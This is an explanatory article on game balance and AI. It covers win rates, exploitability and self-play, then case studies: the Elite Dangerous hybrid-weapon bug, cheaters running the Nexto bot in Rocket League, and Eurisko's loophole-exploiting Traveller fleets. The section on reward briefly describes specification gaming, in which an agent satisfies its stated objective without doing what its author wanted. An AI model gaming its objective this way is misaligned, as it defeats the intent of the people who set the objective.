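# Game balance and AI: how optimising agents find imbalance and exploits, and how to test AI-designed games

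## Balance, exploits and exploitability: the basic terms

Game balance is the degree to which equally skilled players have equal chances of winning and several options are worth choosing. Once a game works, designers adjust its balance by changing prices, damage figures, starting positions and other rules. The traditional method is to watch people play, guess what is wrong, change a number and watch again. Jaffe (2013), in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, estimated that a deep competitive game often needs hundreds of these cycles before its design settles.

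Human testers are slow and expensive, so researchers and studios have tried using programs instead. A program can play far more games than a room of testers, and one that searches hard for ways to win will sometimes find one the designer never considered. It may work because of a bug, a bad rule or merely a weak opponent, and each needs a different fix. The terms for telling these cases apart come from game design and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

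### Fair chances and options worth choosing

Designers disagree about how much the word "balance" covers. The designer and teacher Jesse Schell, whose views Jaffe summarises, uses it for any adjustment that brings a game closer to the experience its designer wants. That is a sensible working attitude, but a program can't measure it. In *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 1*, the fighting-game designer David Sirlin defines balance more narrowly, as a combination of fairness and viable options. A game is fair if players of equal skill have a roughly equal chance of winning, even if they start with different characters or armies. It has viable options if players have many meaningful choices during the game itself.

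A game can be fair and still lack viable options. Suppose both players start with the same ten weapons, and one weapon is best in every situation. Each player wins half the time, so the game is fair, but players have no reason to use the other nine weapons. Something similar happened during development of the shooter *Halo 3*. In a talk that Jaffe recounts, its designer Jaime Griesemer described playtests in which the sniper rifle filled the roles of the other basic weapons so well that players used almost nothing else. The team considered changing the reload time, the clip size, the zoom time, the maximum ammunition and the delay between shots, and ruled out all but one of these changes.

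The rifle was a dominating option: a unit, card or strategy so good that serious players choose it nearly every time. Play is degenerate when it shrinks to one or a few such options against the designer's intention. Richard Garfield, creator of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, calls this "strategic collapse", as Game Developer reported from a talk at New York University. This definition of a dominating option is deliberately looser than the one in strict game theory, where an option dominates another only if it does at least as well against everything the opponent might do. Few cards or weapons pass that test. But as *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a strategy can beat most others and lose only narrowly to its counters. Many players will still choose such a strategy, so the existence of a counter is weak evidence of balance.

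Fairness concerns the whole match, not each moment in it. Sirlin imagines a shooter with eight weapons lying around the map: two excellent, three decent, and three that are generally terrible but very strong against one of the excellent ones. This game may be fine, because players fight over the good weapons and switch when the situation changes. Eight fighting-game characters with the same spread of strength would be unfair, because each player picks a character before the match and cannot switch.

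### Agents, reward and self-play

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Some agents follow instructions that a programmer wrote. Others learn, most commonly through reinforcement learning. In this method, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In a two-player game, the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

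A designer's intentions affect an optimising agent only through the reward and the rules. If the reward counts coins, training will favour collecting coins, even if the agent never finishes the level. This is the root cause of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the stated objective without doing what its author wanted.

In self-play, an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. Self-play needs no records of human games, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. A well-known fault is that an agent that plays only its latest version needs only the few tricks that beat that version, and it can lose the ability to beat older ones. In rock-paper-scissors, it might learn paper to beat its own rock, then scissors to beat its own paper,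 then rock again, and keep cycling without improving.

OpenAI met this problem when it trained OpenAI Five, a system that played the team battle game *Dota 2*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the system played 80 percent of its training games against its current version and 20 percent against past versions, to avoid "strategy collapse". The phrase is close to Garfield's, but Garfield meant that players drop an option because the game makes it a poor choice, while the OpenAI team meant that an agent forgets how to handle opponents it no longer meets. The difference matters to anyone who uses self-play to test balance, because an agent that uses a single weapon may have found a dominating option or may just have trained badly.

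### Win rates, best responses and equilibrium

The basic record for judging balance is a table of win rates. It has a row and a column for each option, and each entry is the share of games that the row's option wins against the column's. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analysed such a table for 14 types of deck in the Pokémon card game, with results from tournaments of at least 50 players in January and February 2026. Three of the decks, each named here after its main card, show how it works:

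| Win rate (%) | against Dragapult | against Charizard | against Gardevoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult | 49.4 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| Charizard | 32.4 | 48.7 | 55.8 |
| Gardevoir | 62.7 | 39.4 | 48.0 |

(A tie counts as a third of a win, so opposite entries add up to a little less than 100.)

A best response is the choice that does best against a given choice by the opponent. You can find it by reading down a column. Among these three decks, the best response to Dragapult is Gardevoir, the best response to Gardevoir is Charizard, and the best response to Charizard is Dragapult. This is a looser form of rock-paper-scissors, a structure that Garfield recommends to designers. He notes that "rock" need only beat "scissors" more than half the time.

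No deck in the circle is best against every opponent, so a player's best choice depends on what other people bring. The metagame is the pattern of which strategies players choose and how those strategies fare against one another, though many players and some researchers use the word more narrowly for whichever characters or strategies are currently dominant. A deck's expected win rate is the average of its win rates against each deck in the field, weighted by how many people play each one. If half the field plays Dragapult and the rest divides evenly between the other two decks, Gardevoir's expected win rate is 0.5 × 62.7 + 0.25 × 39.4 + 0.25 × 48.0, or 53.2 percent. If half the field plays Charizard instead, with a quarter on each of the others, the figure drops to 47.4 percent, although no cards have changed. As Jaffe points out, a character that wins 60 percent of its games does so against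 the opponents people currently choose. Every win rate therefore depends on a player population, meaning the set of human or simulated players whose results went into it.

An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The strategies are often mixed, meaning that a player chooses among several options at random with fixed probabilities. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same average result, called the value of the game.

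Ramos and Soria computed an equilibrium for the 14 Pokémon decks and compared it with what people played. Dragapult was the most popular deck, at 15.5 percent of the field, but its expected win rate against the modelled decks, including itself, was only 46.7 percent, and the equilibrium gave it no weight. Alakazam had the worst expected win rate of the 14, at 44.7 percent, but the equilibrium gave it a weight of 2.5 percent. A deck can do badly against the current field and still be worth playing when everyone chooses decks optimally.

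These results are somewhat noisy. When the researchers redrew the table 10,000 times within its margins of error, Dragapult stayed out of the equilibrium in 77.9 percent of the redraws, but the exact list of decks in it recurred in only 2.1 percent. The model also scores single matches, whereas a real tournament may reward a steadier deck. So I would trust the broad finding that popularity is a poor guide to strength, but put little weight on the exact mix of decks.

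### Exploitability, worked through in rock-paper-scissors

A strategy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) formally defines it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0 because neither side has an advantage.

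Now take a player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent has three simple replies, with these average scores per round:

- Always paper: ½ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = +0.25
- Always rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) = 0
- Always scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × (+1) + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

Paper is the best response, and mixing in rock or scissors can only lower the opponent's average score. The rock-heavy player therefore has an exploitability of 0.25 per round, or 25 points over a hundred rounds. Against a player who picks each move a third of the time, all three replies average 0, so the even mix has an exploitability of zero. It is the game's only equilibrium strategy.

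Exploitability measures the worst case, which can differ a good deal from a player's actual record. Against someone who always plays scissors, the rock-heavy player gains 0.25 per round, while the player who mixes evenly gains nothing. A strategy with zero exploitability is safe, but it may fail to take advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes.

Published exploitability figures also follow different conventions. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines exploitability for a pair of strategies, as the average of what each player could gain by switching. If the rock-heavy player faces someone who plays all three moves equally often, that formula gives 0.125, half the figure above, even though the rock-heavy strategy is the same.

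Human players come close to the even mix overall. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students play 300 rounds each, in groups of six with random pairings. On average, the students chose rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent. Under the scoring above, always playing paper against those totals would earn about 0.04 per round. But the students' choices also depended on the previous round. Winners tended to repeat their move, and in most versions of the experiment losers tended to switch to whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. An opponent who knew the previous round's result could therefore predict the next move better than from the totals alone, so a count of how often a player uses each option can understate exploitability.

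### Three sources of a lopsided result

An exploit is a way of winning or scoring that a game's rules or program permit but its designer did not intend. Exploitability is a property of a player's strategy, not of the game. For example, a player who chooses rock too often in rock-paper-scissors is exploitable, even though the game has no exploits.

An invented war game shows where lopsided results come from. Two players spend gold on archers, knights and pikemen, then send them into battle. The designer wants archers to beat pikemen, pikemen to beat knights, and knights to beat archers.

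An exploit can come from a fault in the program. For example, a game's written rules might let a player sell a unit for the price paid, but a coding error refunds an archer twice if the player sells it on the turn of purchase. Players can then buy and sell archers until they can afford any army they like. Correcting the code fixes this, and the written rules can stay as they are.

**An imbalance in the rules.** The refund works properly, and the program follows the rules. But archers shoot so far that they kill knights before the knights reach them, and they beat either of the other two units bought for the same gold, so every serious player buys archers. There is no bug to fix, so the designer has to change the archers' range or price.

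**A weakness in one player.** The three units now beat one another as intended, but one player buys knights in nine games out of ten. A regular opponent notices, buys pikemen and wins most matches. The losing player needs to vary the army or, if that player is an agent, its developers need to train it better. Making pikemen more expensive would damage a balanced game.

*Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (2023) instead classifies imbalance as an implementation fault, on the grounds that the game behaves differently from what its design led people to expect. This works for cataloguing complaints, but it doesn't show whether a programmer or a designer needs to fix the problem.

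A win rate alone cannot show which source caused a lopsided record, since any of them can produce one. Comparing the program's behaviour with the written rules will expose a coding fault if the rules are clear enough. Telling a bad rule from a weak player is harder. The natural test is to let the losing side search for a best response. If a good reply exists, the fault lies with the player who missed it. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence that the rule is bad. Sirlin, in *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2*, warns that testers often declare a strategy unbeatable when counters exist, and that it can take years to work out what is really effective.

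In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six language models a version in which one of the first player's two prizes for matching was larger than the other. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose each action with equal probability, because the second player's prizes have not changed and an even split makes neither of the second player's actions better than the other. At the largest prize tested, all six models chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95 percent of their answers when they reasoned before choosing. In many of the answers Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then settled on one action.

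The rules and the program had no faults, so the fix had to change how the models played. Foster offered them a random-number tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most of their decisions, and Foster could no longer detect any profit for an opponent who had studied their choices. Against the other four models, such an opponent still gained about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. One of those four, Gemma 4, used the tool in only 7 percent of its decisions when the prizes were uneven, which is when it needed the tool most.

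## Two incidents in live games: Elite Dangerous and Rocket League

Faults in the program, the rules and the players are harder to separate in a live game than in an invented war game, because they can occur together and people outside the studio see only that one side keeps winning. *Elite Dangerous* and *Rocket League* both had well-publicised trouble with AI opponents that were too strong, but for very different reasons. In *Elite Dangerous*, a coding fault gave some weapons the wrong values, and several news outlets reported that the AI had invented new weapons. In *Rocket League*, the program worked normally, but cheaters used a trained agent to play for them.

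### Impossible weapons in Elite Dangerous

*Elite Dangerous* is an online space game from Frontier Developments in which players fly spaceships, trade and fight. The game controls many of the other ships, which players call NPCs (non-player characters). Game developers call the code that controls NPCs "AI", whether or not it learns.

In late May 2016 Frontier released version 2.1, The Engineers, which let characters called engineers upgrade players' weapons and other equipment. NPCs had upgrades too, and Frontier made high-ranking NPCs harder to beat. Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016) adds that players found NPCs pulling them out of fast travel and into fights much more often. These changes would have made the game harder even if all the code had worked.

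Some NPCs also seemed to break the game's rules. Players posted videos of them firing plasma weapons in long, rapid streams. On Frontier's forum, one player listed what should have prevented this: the weapon has to reload, and each shot drains the ship's power and heats the ship. By this player's rough guess, an NPC had fired about 40 plasma shots in a row, which would have left a player's ship without power and badly overheated. The player reasonably but wrongly concluded that NPC weapons had different stats from players' weapons, despite Frontier's assurances that NPCs followed the same rules as everyone else.

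In *NPC AI Engineers and Bi-Weave Shields*, Frontier conceded that the new difficulty had missed its target, whether through bugs or for other reasons. As a first step, the studio removed almost all the upgrades from NPCs through its servers that same day and opened two threads for bug reports. Players were already discussing the removal on 31 May in *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016), a thread on a fan forum.

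In a second announcement, *NPC AI update*, Frontier's head of community management, Zac Antonaci, wrote that the cause was a networking issue that had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities". One result was a railgun with the fire rate of a pulse laser. Antonaci also said that Frontier had not weakened the AI itself.

Frontier released the fix on 3 June, and Brett C's patch notes for *Elite Dangerous* describe it as "Fix NPCs ending up with overpowered hybrid weapons". The same patch made the highest-ranking NPCs slightly rarer. Frontier then refunded the insurance costs of every ship that players had lost since the update, without checking which losses involved hybrid weapons.

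This did not settle the matter, and on 22 June Frontier released another patch, whose notes Loriath (2016) copied in *Patch 2.1.03 incoming*. The patch fixed a fault in how NPC ships rotated. It also cut their upgrades substantially, so that only the top two ranks were sure to have any and ranks below Master had none. In *Insurance Reimbursements & Revivals*, Frontier also announced refunds for losses between 3 and 22 June. A player in that thread attributed the second round to the rotation fault, which had let large ships outmanoeuvre much smaller ones.

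The complaint that NPCs were too strong had at least three causes within a month: the hybrid weapons, the rotation fault, and difficulty settings that Frontier had chosen and then reconsidered. A count of ships lost to NPCs would not have distinguished between them.

### How a railgun came to fire like a shotgun

Mark Allen (2016), the Frontier programmer who wrote the faulty code and then repaired it, gave the technical explanation in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Allen posted it on 1 June, two days before the patch.

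Each weapon in the game has a block of about 40 to 50 values. They cover obvious properties such as range and rate of fire, and obscure ones such as how quickly a laser beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. Frontier allowed almost any combination of values. Allen's example is a laser shotgun, which a developer could make by setting a pulse laser's rounds per shot to 12. Players' ships, NPCs and space stations all used this system.

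The program finds a weapon's values through a pointer, a record of where they are stored in the computer's memory. Before version 2.1, the pointer led to standard data that the game had loaded from its files. Upgrades complicated this because the program had to build an upgraded weapon's values from a standard weapon plus a set of changes. Allen therefore rewrote the system so that a pointer could lead to either kind of data and the rest of the code could handle both in the same way.

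The other ingredient was networking. When several players share a region of space, one player's machine controls a given NPC ship. If that player moves out of range, control has to pass to another player's machine. In Allen's main example, the fault went like this:

1. Control of an NPC ship armed with a railgun passes from one machine to another.
2. During the transfer, the railgun's pointer ends up leading to the values for a slugshot, a weapon that works like a shotgun. Allen blames a specific sequence of events, some performance optimisations and a misunderstanding of one networking function.
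3. The NPC fires. The program looks up the slugshot's values to decide when to shoot, how much ammunition and power to use, and how much heat to generate.
4. The slugshot's values call for 12 rounds per shot, so the program requests 12 rounds.
5. A separate part of the program, the weapon manager, produces the rounds. It does not use the faulty pointer and correctly identifies the weapon as a railgun, so it fires 12 railgun shots.

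The NPC fired a burst from the railgun but used the power and produced the heat of a slugshot. The players had wondered why the ships did not overheat; the program was calculating heat for a different weapon. Almost any two weapons could combine this way. In testing, Allen saw cannons fire as fast as multicannons, and a huge plasma accelerator fire on every frame because it was using a beam laser's values. The extra shots were often only a visual effect, but more rarely they did damage, depending on which machine had the fault.

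A dangling pointer is one that no longer leads to the right data. Many dangling pointers lead to meaningless data, which crashes the program or fails one of its built-in sanity checks. Here the pointer always led to valid data for some weapon, so the checks passed even though the railgun had the slugshot's values. To catch the error, the program would have needed to check that a weapon and its values matched, or that their combined effect, such as damage per second, was plausible.

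The bug did not affect players' own ships because control of them is never transferred. As Allen put it, "it's rather hard to move out of range of yourself". The player who suspected separate rules for NPCs had challenged Frontier to reproduce the bug on a player's ship. Nobody could, because of this difference in networking. NPCs and players had the same combat rules.

Frontier's first response, taking upgrades away from NPCs, also happened to make the bug rarer. Allen explained that the bug occurred more often when a session had more modified weapons. An improvement after a balance change is therefore weak evidence about what was wrong, since someone who saw only that complaints had fallen could easily have concluded that the upgrades had been too powerful and that the problem was solved.

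It is less clear why beta testing missed the fault. A forum moderator, Javert, asked Allen whether it had been introduced just before release or the testers had overlooked it, but Allen's post does not address the question. One tester in the thread reported playing mostly alone or in a private group and concentrating on missions. Another had spent most of the beta with the engineers. People who played alone would not have seen the bug, since there was no second machine to take control of an NPC. But a tester who fought often, nearly always in the mode open to everyone, had not noticed any cheating either.

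Another player complained that the AI had worked fine in the beta and that Frontier must have released a different build. Frontier's launch-day notes list changes made since the previous update, so a late error is possible, but the evidence is thin. The best guess is that the fault occurred only when upgraded weapons, several players and a badly timed transfer coincided, which happened too rarely in the beta for anyone to report it.

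In Allen's account, the NPCs fired the weapons they had, and an error in the program gave those weapons the wrong numbers. The NPCs did not design the weapons, choose the combinations or learn from experience that they worked.

### How the bug became an AI that "went rogue"

The press described the incident differently. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) called the problem a bug but also said that the AI "was crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended", and connected this to the update's new crafting feature. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* ruled out crafting from recipes but said that the AI was "building entirely new WMDs". That article reported on the finished patch, so Allen's explanation had already been public for more than a day.

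MCV's *Developers didn't expect NPCs to create super weapons* drew on Kotaku's report but attributed to Frontier the statement that its designers had never intended the AI to craft these weapons. That was the Kotaku reporter's own description. In its announcements, Frontier said that a fault had produced the weapons.

Frontier's wording was partly to blame. Saying that a networking issue "allowed the NPC AI to merge" weapons makes it sound as if the AI took an opportunity. Antonaci also joked that the team did not think the AI had become sentient "in a Skynet-style uprising", a reference to the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and headline writers used the joke. Most of the coverage quoted the networking explanation, but the headlines and the verbs "created", "built" and "developed" suggested that the NPCs had done something clever.

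That version persists in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, which lists the case as incident 38. *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*, the database's entry, describes "an AI system that went rogue" and began to create impossibly powerful weapons. The entry collects 11 reports, some of them later roundups of AI failures. It gives two dates, 26 May and 2 June 2016. The earlier one makes more sense as a starting date, since Frontier had already removed the NPCs' upgrades by 31 May.

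One of the database's classification schemes labels the case a failure of "Specification", which it defines as behaviour that did not match what a system's designer or operator truly intended. Read literally, this covers nearly any bug, but in AI research the word usually suggests a system that pursued a badly stated objective, and no objective was involved here. The entry also lists "Videogame play" as the data that the AI used or learned from, although Allen describes no training data. Under a second scheme, a program automatically classified the case as a lack of capability or robustness and named the AI as the cause.

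A researcher who used such a database to estimate how often specification failures occur would count a misdirected pointer among them. The incident is good evidence that an ordinary coding fault can look like ingenuity from the outside, and that a studio may need to read the code to tell the difference. It is not evidence of how learned agents behave, although a trained agent in the same build might conceivably have discovered that transfers of control sometimes produced better weapons, and learned to provoke those transfers.

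### Trained bots in Rocket League

*Rocket League* is a football game played with cars, made by Psyonix, which Epic Games owns. Its ranked mode rates players and matches those with similar ratings. In early January 2023, players began posting clips of opponents with suspiciously perfect control of the ball. These opponents were copies of Nexto, a bot that really had learned to play.

Nexto came from the community around RLGym, a tool that connects *Rocket League* to reinforcement learning software. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* explains that such a bot might be rewarded for moving the ball closer to the opponent's goal. Training takes many hours of simulated matches, and Kotaku Australia describes it as bots playing against bots. RLGym co-author Aech called choosing the rewards "an art all to itself" and said that Nexto had been exceptionally difficult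 to make.

The developers had built Nexto for fun and learning. Psyonix allows people to practise against bots, but the usual software for running them does not work in online matches. According to MMOBomb's *Not Only Can Players Beat Me In Rocket League*, someone wrote their own workaround. Nexto had finished its training by then, and it does not learn while it plays.

Nexto mostly stayed on the ground, although skilled Rocket League players often fly their cars at the ball. Slashdot's *Cheaters Hacked an AI Bot and Beat the Rocket League Elite* quotes a Wired article in which a player named Wilen said that the bot would wait for the ball to drop, catch it on the roof of the car and dribble it perfectly towards the goal. Gizmodo reported that Nexto could fake out skilled human players and flick the ball into the net.

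It is harder to say how highly Nexto ranked. Kotaku Australia called it "God-tier", which doesn't specify a rank. Zealan, who takes an interest in machine learning, is more measured in The Broodle's repost of the Wired article, calling Nexto "already superhuman in some situations" and expecting bots better than any professional within a couple of years. This is consistent with a bot that was very strong at close control and could beat good players, but was not yet the best player overall. Clips are a poor basis for a more exact ranking because people post the matches in which the bot looked unbeatable.

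The rules of *Rocket League* had not changed, and no car could do anything the game did not normally allow. The imbalance was between people who played for themselves and people who had a program play for them. Two copies of Nexto would still have had equal chances against each other, so the game remained fair in Sirlin's sense. The cheating broke the assumption that ranked opponents were people of similar skill playing for themselves.

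A simple check of win rates could easily have missed this, because the rating system matches a winning bot with stronger opponents until it wins only about half its matches. The account's recent record then looks ordinary. The bot still harms the players it beats on the way up and those who have to play against it once its rating settles.

The matches also do not show that dribbling along the ground is too strong a tactic. Nexto may have won by dribbling because it could control the ball more precisely than people can. If so, changing the rules to weaken dribbling would have punished human players who dribble. A better test would pit equally capable agents with different styles against one another.

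The case shows that a group outside the studio could train an agent in simulated matches and have it beat skilled people in a commercial game. But the reports describe Nexto playing *Rocket League* very well, and none of the play they describe relies on a loophole that the game's designers had missed. Its presence in ranked matches was also the result of people entering it. Clips of its victories cannot show how exploitable Nexto itself was. Because it did not learn during matches, any weakness an opponent found would have remained until someone retrained it.

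*AI Bots Used for Cheating in Rocket League Competitive Matches*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, correctly attributes the harm to people who used the bots to cheat. An AI system wrote the entry, which describes its case more accurately than the AI Incident Database describes the *Elite Dangerous* incident.

Psyonix treated the use of bots as cheating and did not change the game's rules. By 11 January it had confirmed that "a small number of players" were using bots in ranked matches, as Johnson (2023) reported in *Rocket League Is Starting To See Players Use AI To Cheat*. Within weeks it banned a batch of accounts. GameSpot's *Rocket League Dev Banned More Accounts Using Bots, Adding More Anti-Cheat Features* says the bans were meant to cover the "vast majority" of accounts that Psyonix had caught using bots since the end of 2022. The studio also added unspecified countermeasures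 and a way to report suspected bots. Nexto's developers planned to keep their next bot within their own group, according to *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League*.

This did not get rid of the bots. More than three years later, PC Gamer's *Easy Anti-Cheat arrives in Rocket League* still described them "whizzing around in high rank matches". On 28 April 2026, Psyonix began requiring Easy Anti-Cheat, a program that looks for bots and other unauthorised software, for online play on PC. Eliaçık's *Easy Anti-Cheat in Rocket League* (2026) lists ranked and casual online matches, private matches and tournaments among the modes that require it. Epic Games' *Easy Anti-Cheat is now available in Rocket League* (2026) says the program also detects banned players who try to return.

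Because of the change, honest players can no longer use mods online. BakkesMod, a set of extra features and training tools, had more than 750,000 daily users when its developers decided to end it. When Psyonix announced the change, one commenter quoted by Insider Gaming claimed that the bots already had a way around the new software. The commenter gave no evidence and was writing before the launch, so the claim is better evidence of players' low expectations than of whether the software works.

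## A program that found the winning fleet: Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, relied heavily on flaws in a game's rules, unlike Nexto, which beat people by playing *Rocket League* well. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets for a war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, and won both times with ships that made little sense as warships but suited the game's rules very well. The wins became a famous early success for AI, but Lenat did much of the work himself, and at least one human rival arrived at a similar fleet.

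### A trillion credits to spend

*Traveller* is a science-fiction role-playing game from Game Designers' Workshop. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player spent up to a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fought other players' fleets. As Douglas Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983), players first designed individual ships, trading armour against speed, fuel and weapons, and then combined them into a fleet that met certain requirements, such as being able to refuel. Each ship had about 50 adjustable factors with roughly ten possible values each, which allows something like 10⁵⁰ different ships before the rules exclude any. A fleet could include up to 100 ships.

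The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won. The game's designers had already looked for the best fleet using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix of quantities within fixed limits. They arrived at about 20 huge ships. Most players reached a similar conclusion, and Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of this kind to start from. This starting fleet had 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one enormous gun.

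### How Eurisko searched for a fleet

Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed its rules into Eurisko as 146 concepts, such as armour, missile and crew damage. Each concept was a record with labelled slots, and a slot called Worth held a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful the item was on a ship.

The Energy Gun started with a Worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns. Nearly all the simulated ships soon did, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. Like a win rate, this score depended on the player population, here Eurisko's own fleets. Energy guns might have deserved a higher score against the lightly armoured ships that most people brought to the tournament.

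The search repeated these steps:

1. Eurisko changed a fleet, for example by altering the number of ships or their weapons, and discarded any version that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It compared the fleets and wrote several rules of thumb, each of which would have favoured the winner.
4. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
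5. It used the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

The first changes were random, but it soon became clear that more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour were all better. Sometimes three fleets beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved, lowered their worth and tried a very different fleet.

One of Eurisko's most general findings was that the best choice was usually near an extreme but not at it. The final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100, and most had an agility of 2, just above the minimum.

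Some of Eurisko's rules were right for the wrong reason. Energy guns cannot hit anything at long range, so Eurisko concluded that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, but the main problem with energy guns had been armour.

Lenat read the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He put the total computing time at 1,300 hours. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reported about 10,000 simulated battles. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since they would allow about eight minutes per battle.

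### Ninety-six ships against twenty

The 1981 tournament took place in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, collins355 reproduces the list of Lenat's ships. Seventy-five belonged to one class of slow ship, built from cheap hollowed-out asteroids, with very thick armour and many small missile batteries. The other 21 had special jobs, such as carrying fuel or destroying particular kinds of enemy.

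Most opponents had about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, including the first of the tournament, the numbers fell like this:

| Exchanges of fire | Lenat's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

After Lenat had lost 50 ships and sunk 19, one more exchange finished the opponent. The opponent sank more ships in every exchange but lost a larger share of its own fleet. In the first exchange, Lenat lost 16 percent of his ships and the opponent lost 25 percent. Since each big ship could usually sink at most one target at a time, every loss also cut the damage the opponent could do in the next exchange.

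The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. The next few gave up in the first or second round of combat.

The fleet's strangest ships came from an accident in the simulations. One side had lost everything except a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it, round after round. Eurisko made small, agile ships a design rule, then searched for a ship that could destroy one. It found a slow, unarmoured ship with the best available targeting computer and one huge weapon that was easy to aim. Almost any normal warship would have destroyed this ship quickly. Lenat's paper mentions one unhittable ship and a couple of these hunters, but the published list has seven unhittable ships and three hunters.

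These ships mattered only in the final, where the opponent also had heavily armoured ships with few large guns. Lenat explained that if his fleet started losing, he would leave only the unhittable ship at the front, withdraw the rest for repairs and then begin the battle again, as many times as necessary. The opponent, who had no fast ship and nothing that could hit one, surrendered, so Lenat never had to use the tactic in a tournament battle.

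### The loopholes and their proposed repairs

Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, reviewed the first year in a draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982). A copy dated 4 February 1982 survives in Lenat's files at Stanford. The draft shows which rules made a fleet like Lenat's so effective.

Housman considered missiles the game's biggest problem. They weighed nothing, and a one-ton turret could fire three every turn without running out. A well-armoured fleet could therefore keep firing until it wore the enemy down. Housman proposed limiting each launcher to ten missiles and storing extras at 30 to the ton, so that a ship built for a long fight would have to give up space to ammunition.

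Some ships were unhittable because of how the game resolved shots. Players rolled two dice against a target number adjusted for the ship's size, agility and other properties. For some ships, that number was higher than 12, the most that two dice can show. Under Housman's repair, a roll of 12 would always hit a fighter. The chance of rolling 12 is only 1 in 36, but a fleet with hundreds of missile batteries would soon roll one.

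Another loophole involved batteries, which are groups of weapons that fire together. Each hit destroyed one battery if the ship had several of that type, but only weakened a lone battery by a step, so a lone battery could absorb several hits. Designers therefore bought lone batteries as extra armour, and most of Lenat's ships carried a single laser for this reason. Housman wanted one hit to destroy any battery mounted in turrets, except on ships under 500 tons. Larger weapons would still weaken in steps.

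Damaged ships could also withdraw and repair themselves very quickly. The draft reports games of more than 400 turns without a conclusion, including one figure of 550 turns. Housman proposed banning repairs in tournaments, limiting the time for each turn and scoring partly damaged ships so that an unfinished game could have a winner. Lenat's threat in the final depended on several of these rules together. The unhittable ship would give the other ships time to repair, and their missiles would never run out.

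Players still argue about the fleet's fuel arrangements. Lenat's ships reached the battle with disposable fuel tanks, which left them without enough fuel to go home. In Pete's forum thread, *CT Only*, one player argues that the organisers should have disqualified the fleet for this. Another quotes the entry rules, which required a squadron to be able to jump a certain distance but did not mention a return trip. Housman's draft would have required tugs for the tanks and counted only surviving ships that could still make a short jump.

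Lenat gives another example, in which a hit on a ship's crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship at full strength. Linear programming assumes that effects rise in proportion to quantities, so it handles thresholds like this badly. That may help explain why the designers' own calculations missed fleets like Lenat's.

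All these advantages came from rules that worked as written. Correcting a program, as Frontier did for the hybrid weapons in *Elite Dangerous*, would not have removed them. The organisers had to change the rules. Lenat confirms that they banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. It is unclear how many of Housman's other proposals they adopted.

### The second win

Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only a week or so before the tournament. That would have been too little time to find a winning fleet in the first year. But the copy of Housman's draft suggests that Lenat may have known for months roughly what would change.

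According to Lenat's paper, the new rules made many of the old designs illegal or useless, but most of Eurisko's general rules of thumb still worked. The preference for near-extremes quickly produced a ship that had almost no defences and filled a key role. Most of the 1982 fleet was very fast and had no armour. The fleet again had no large guns, although the organisers had made them much cheaper. The opponent in the final again resigned without firing.

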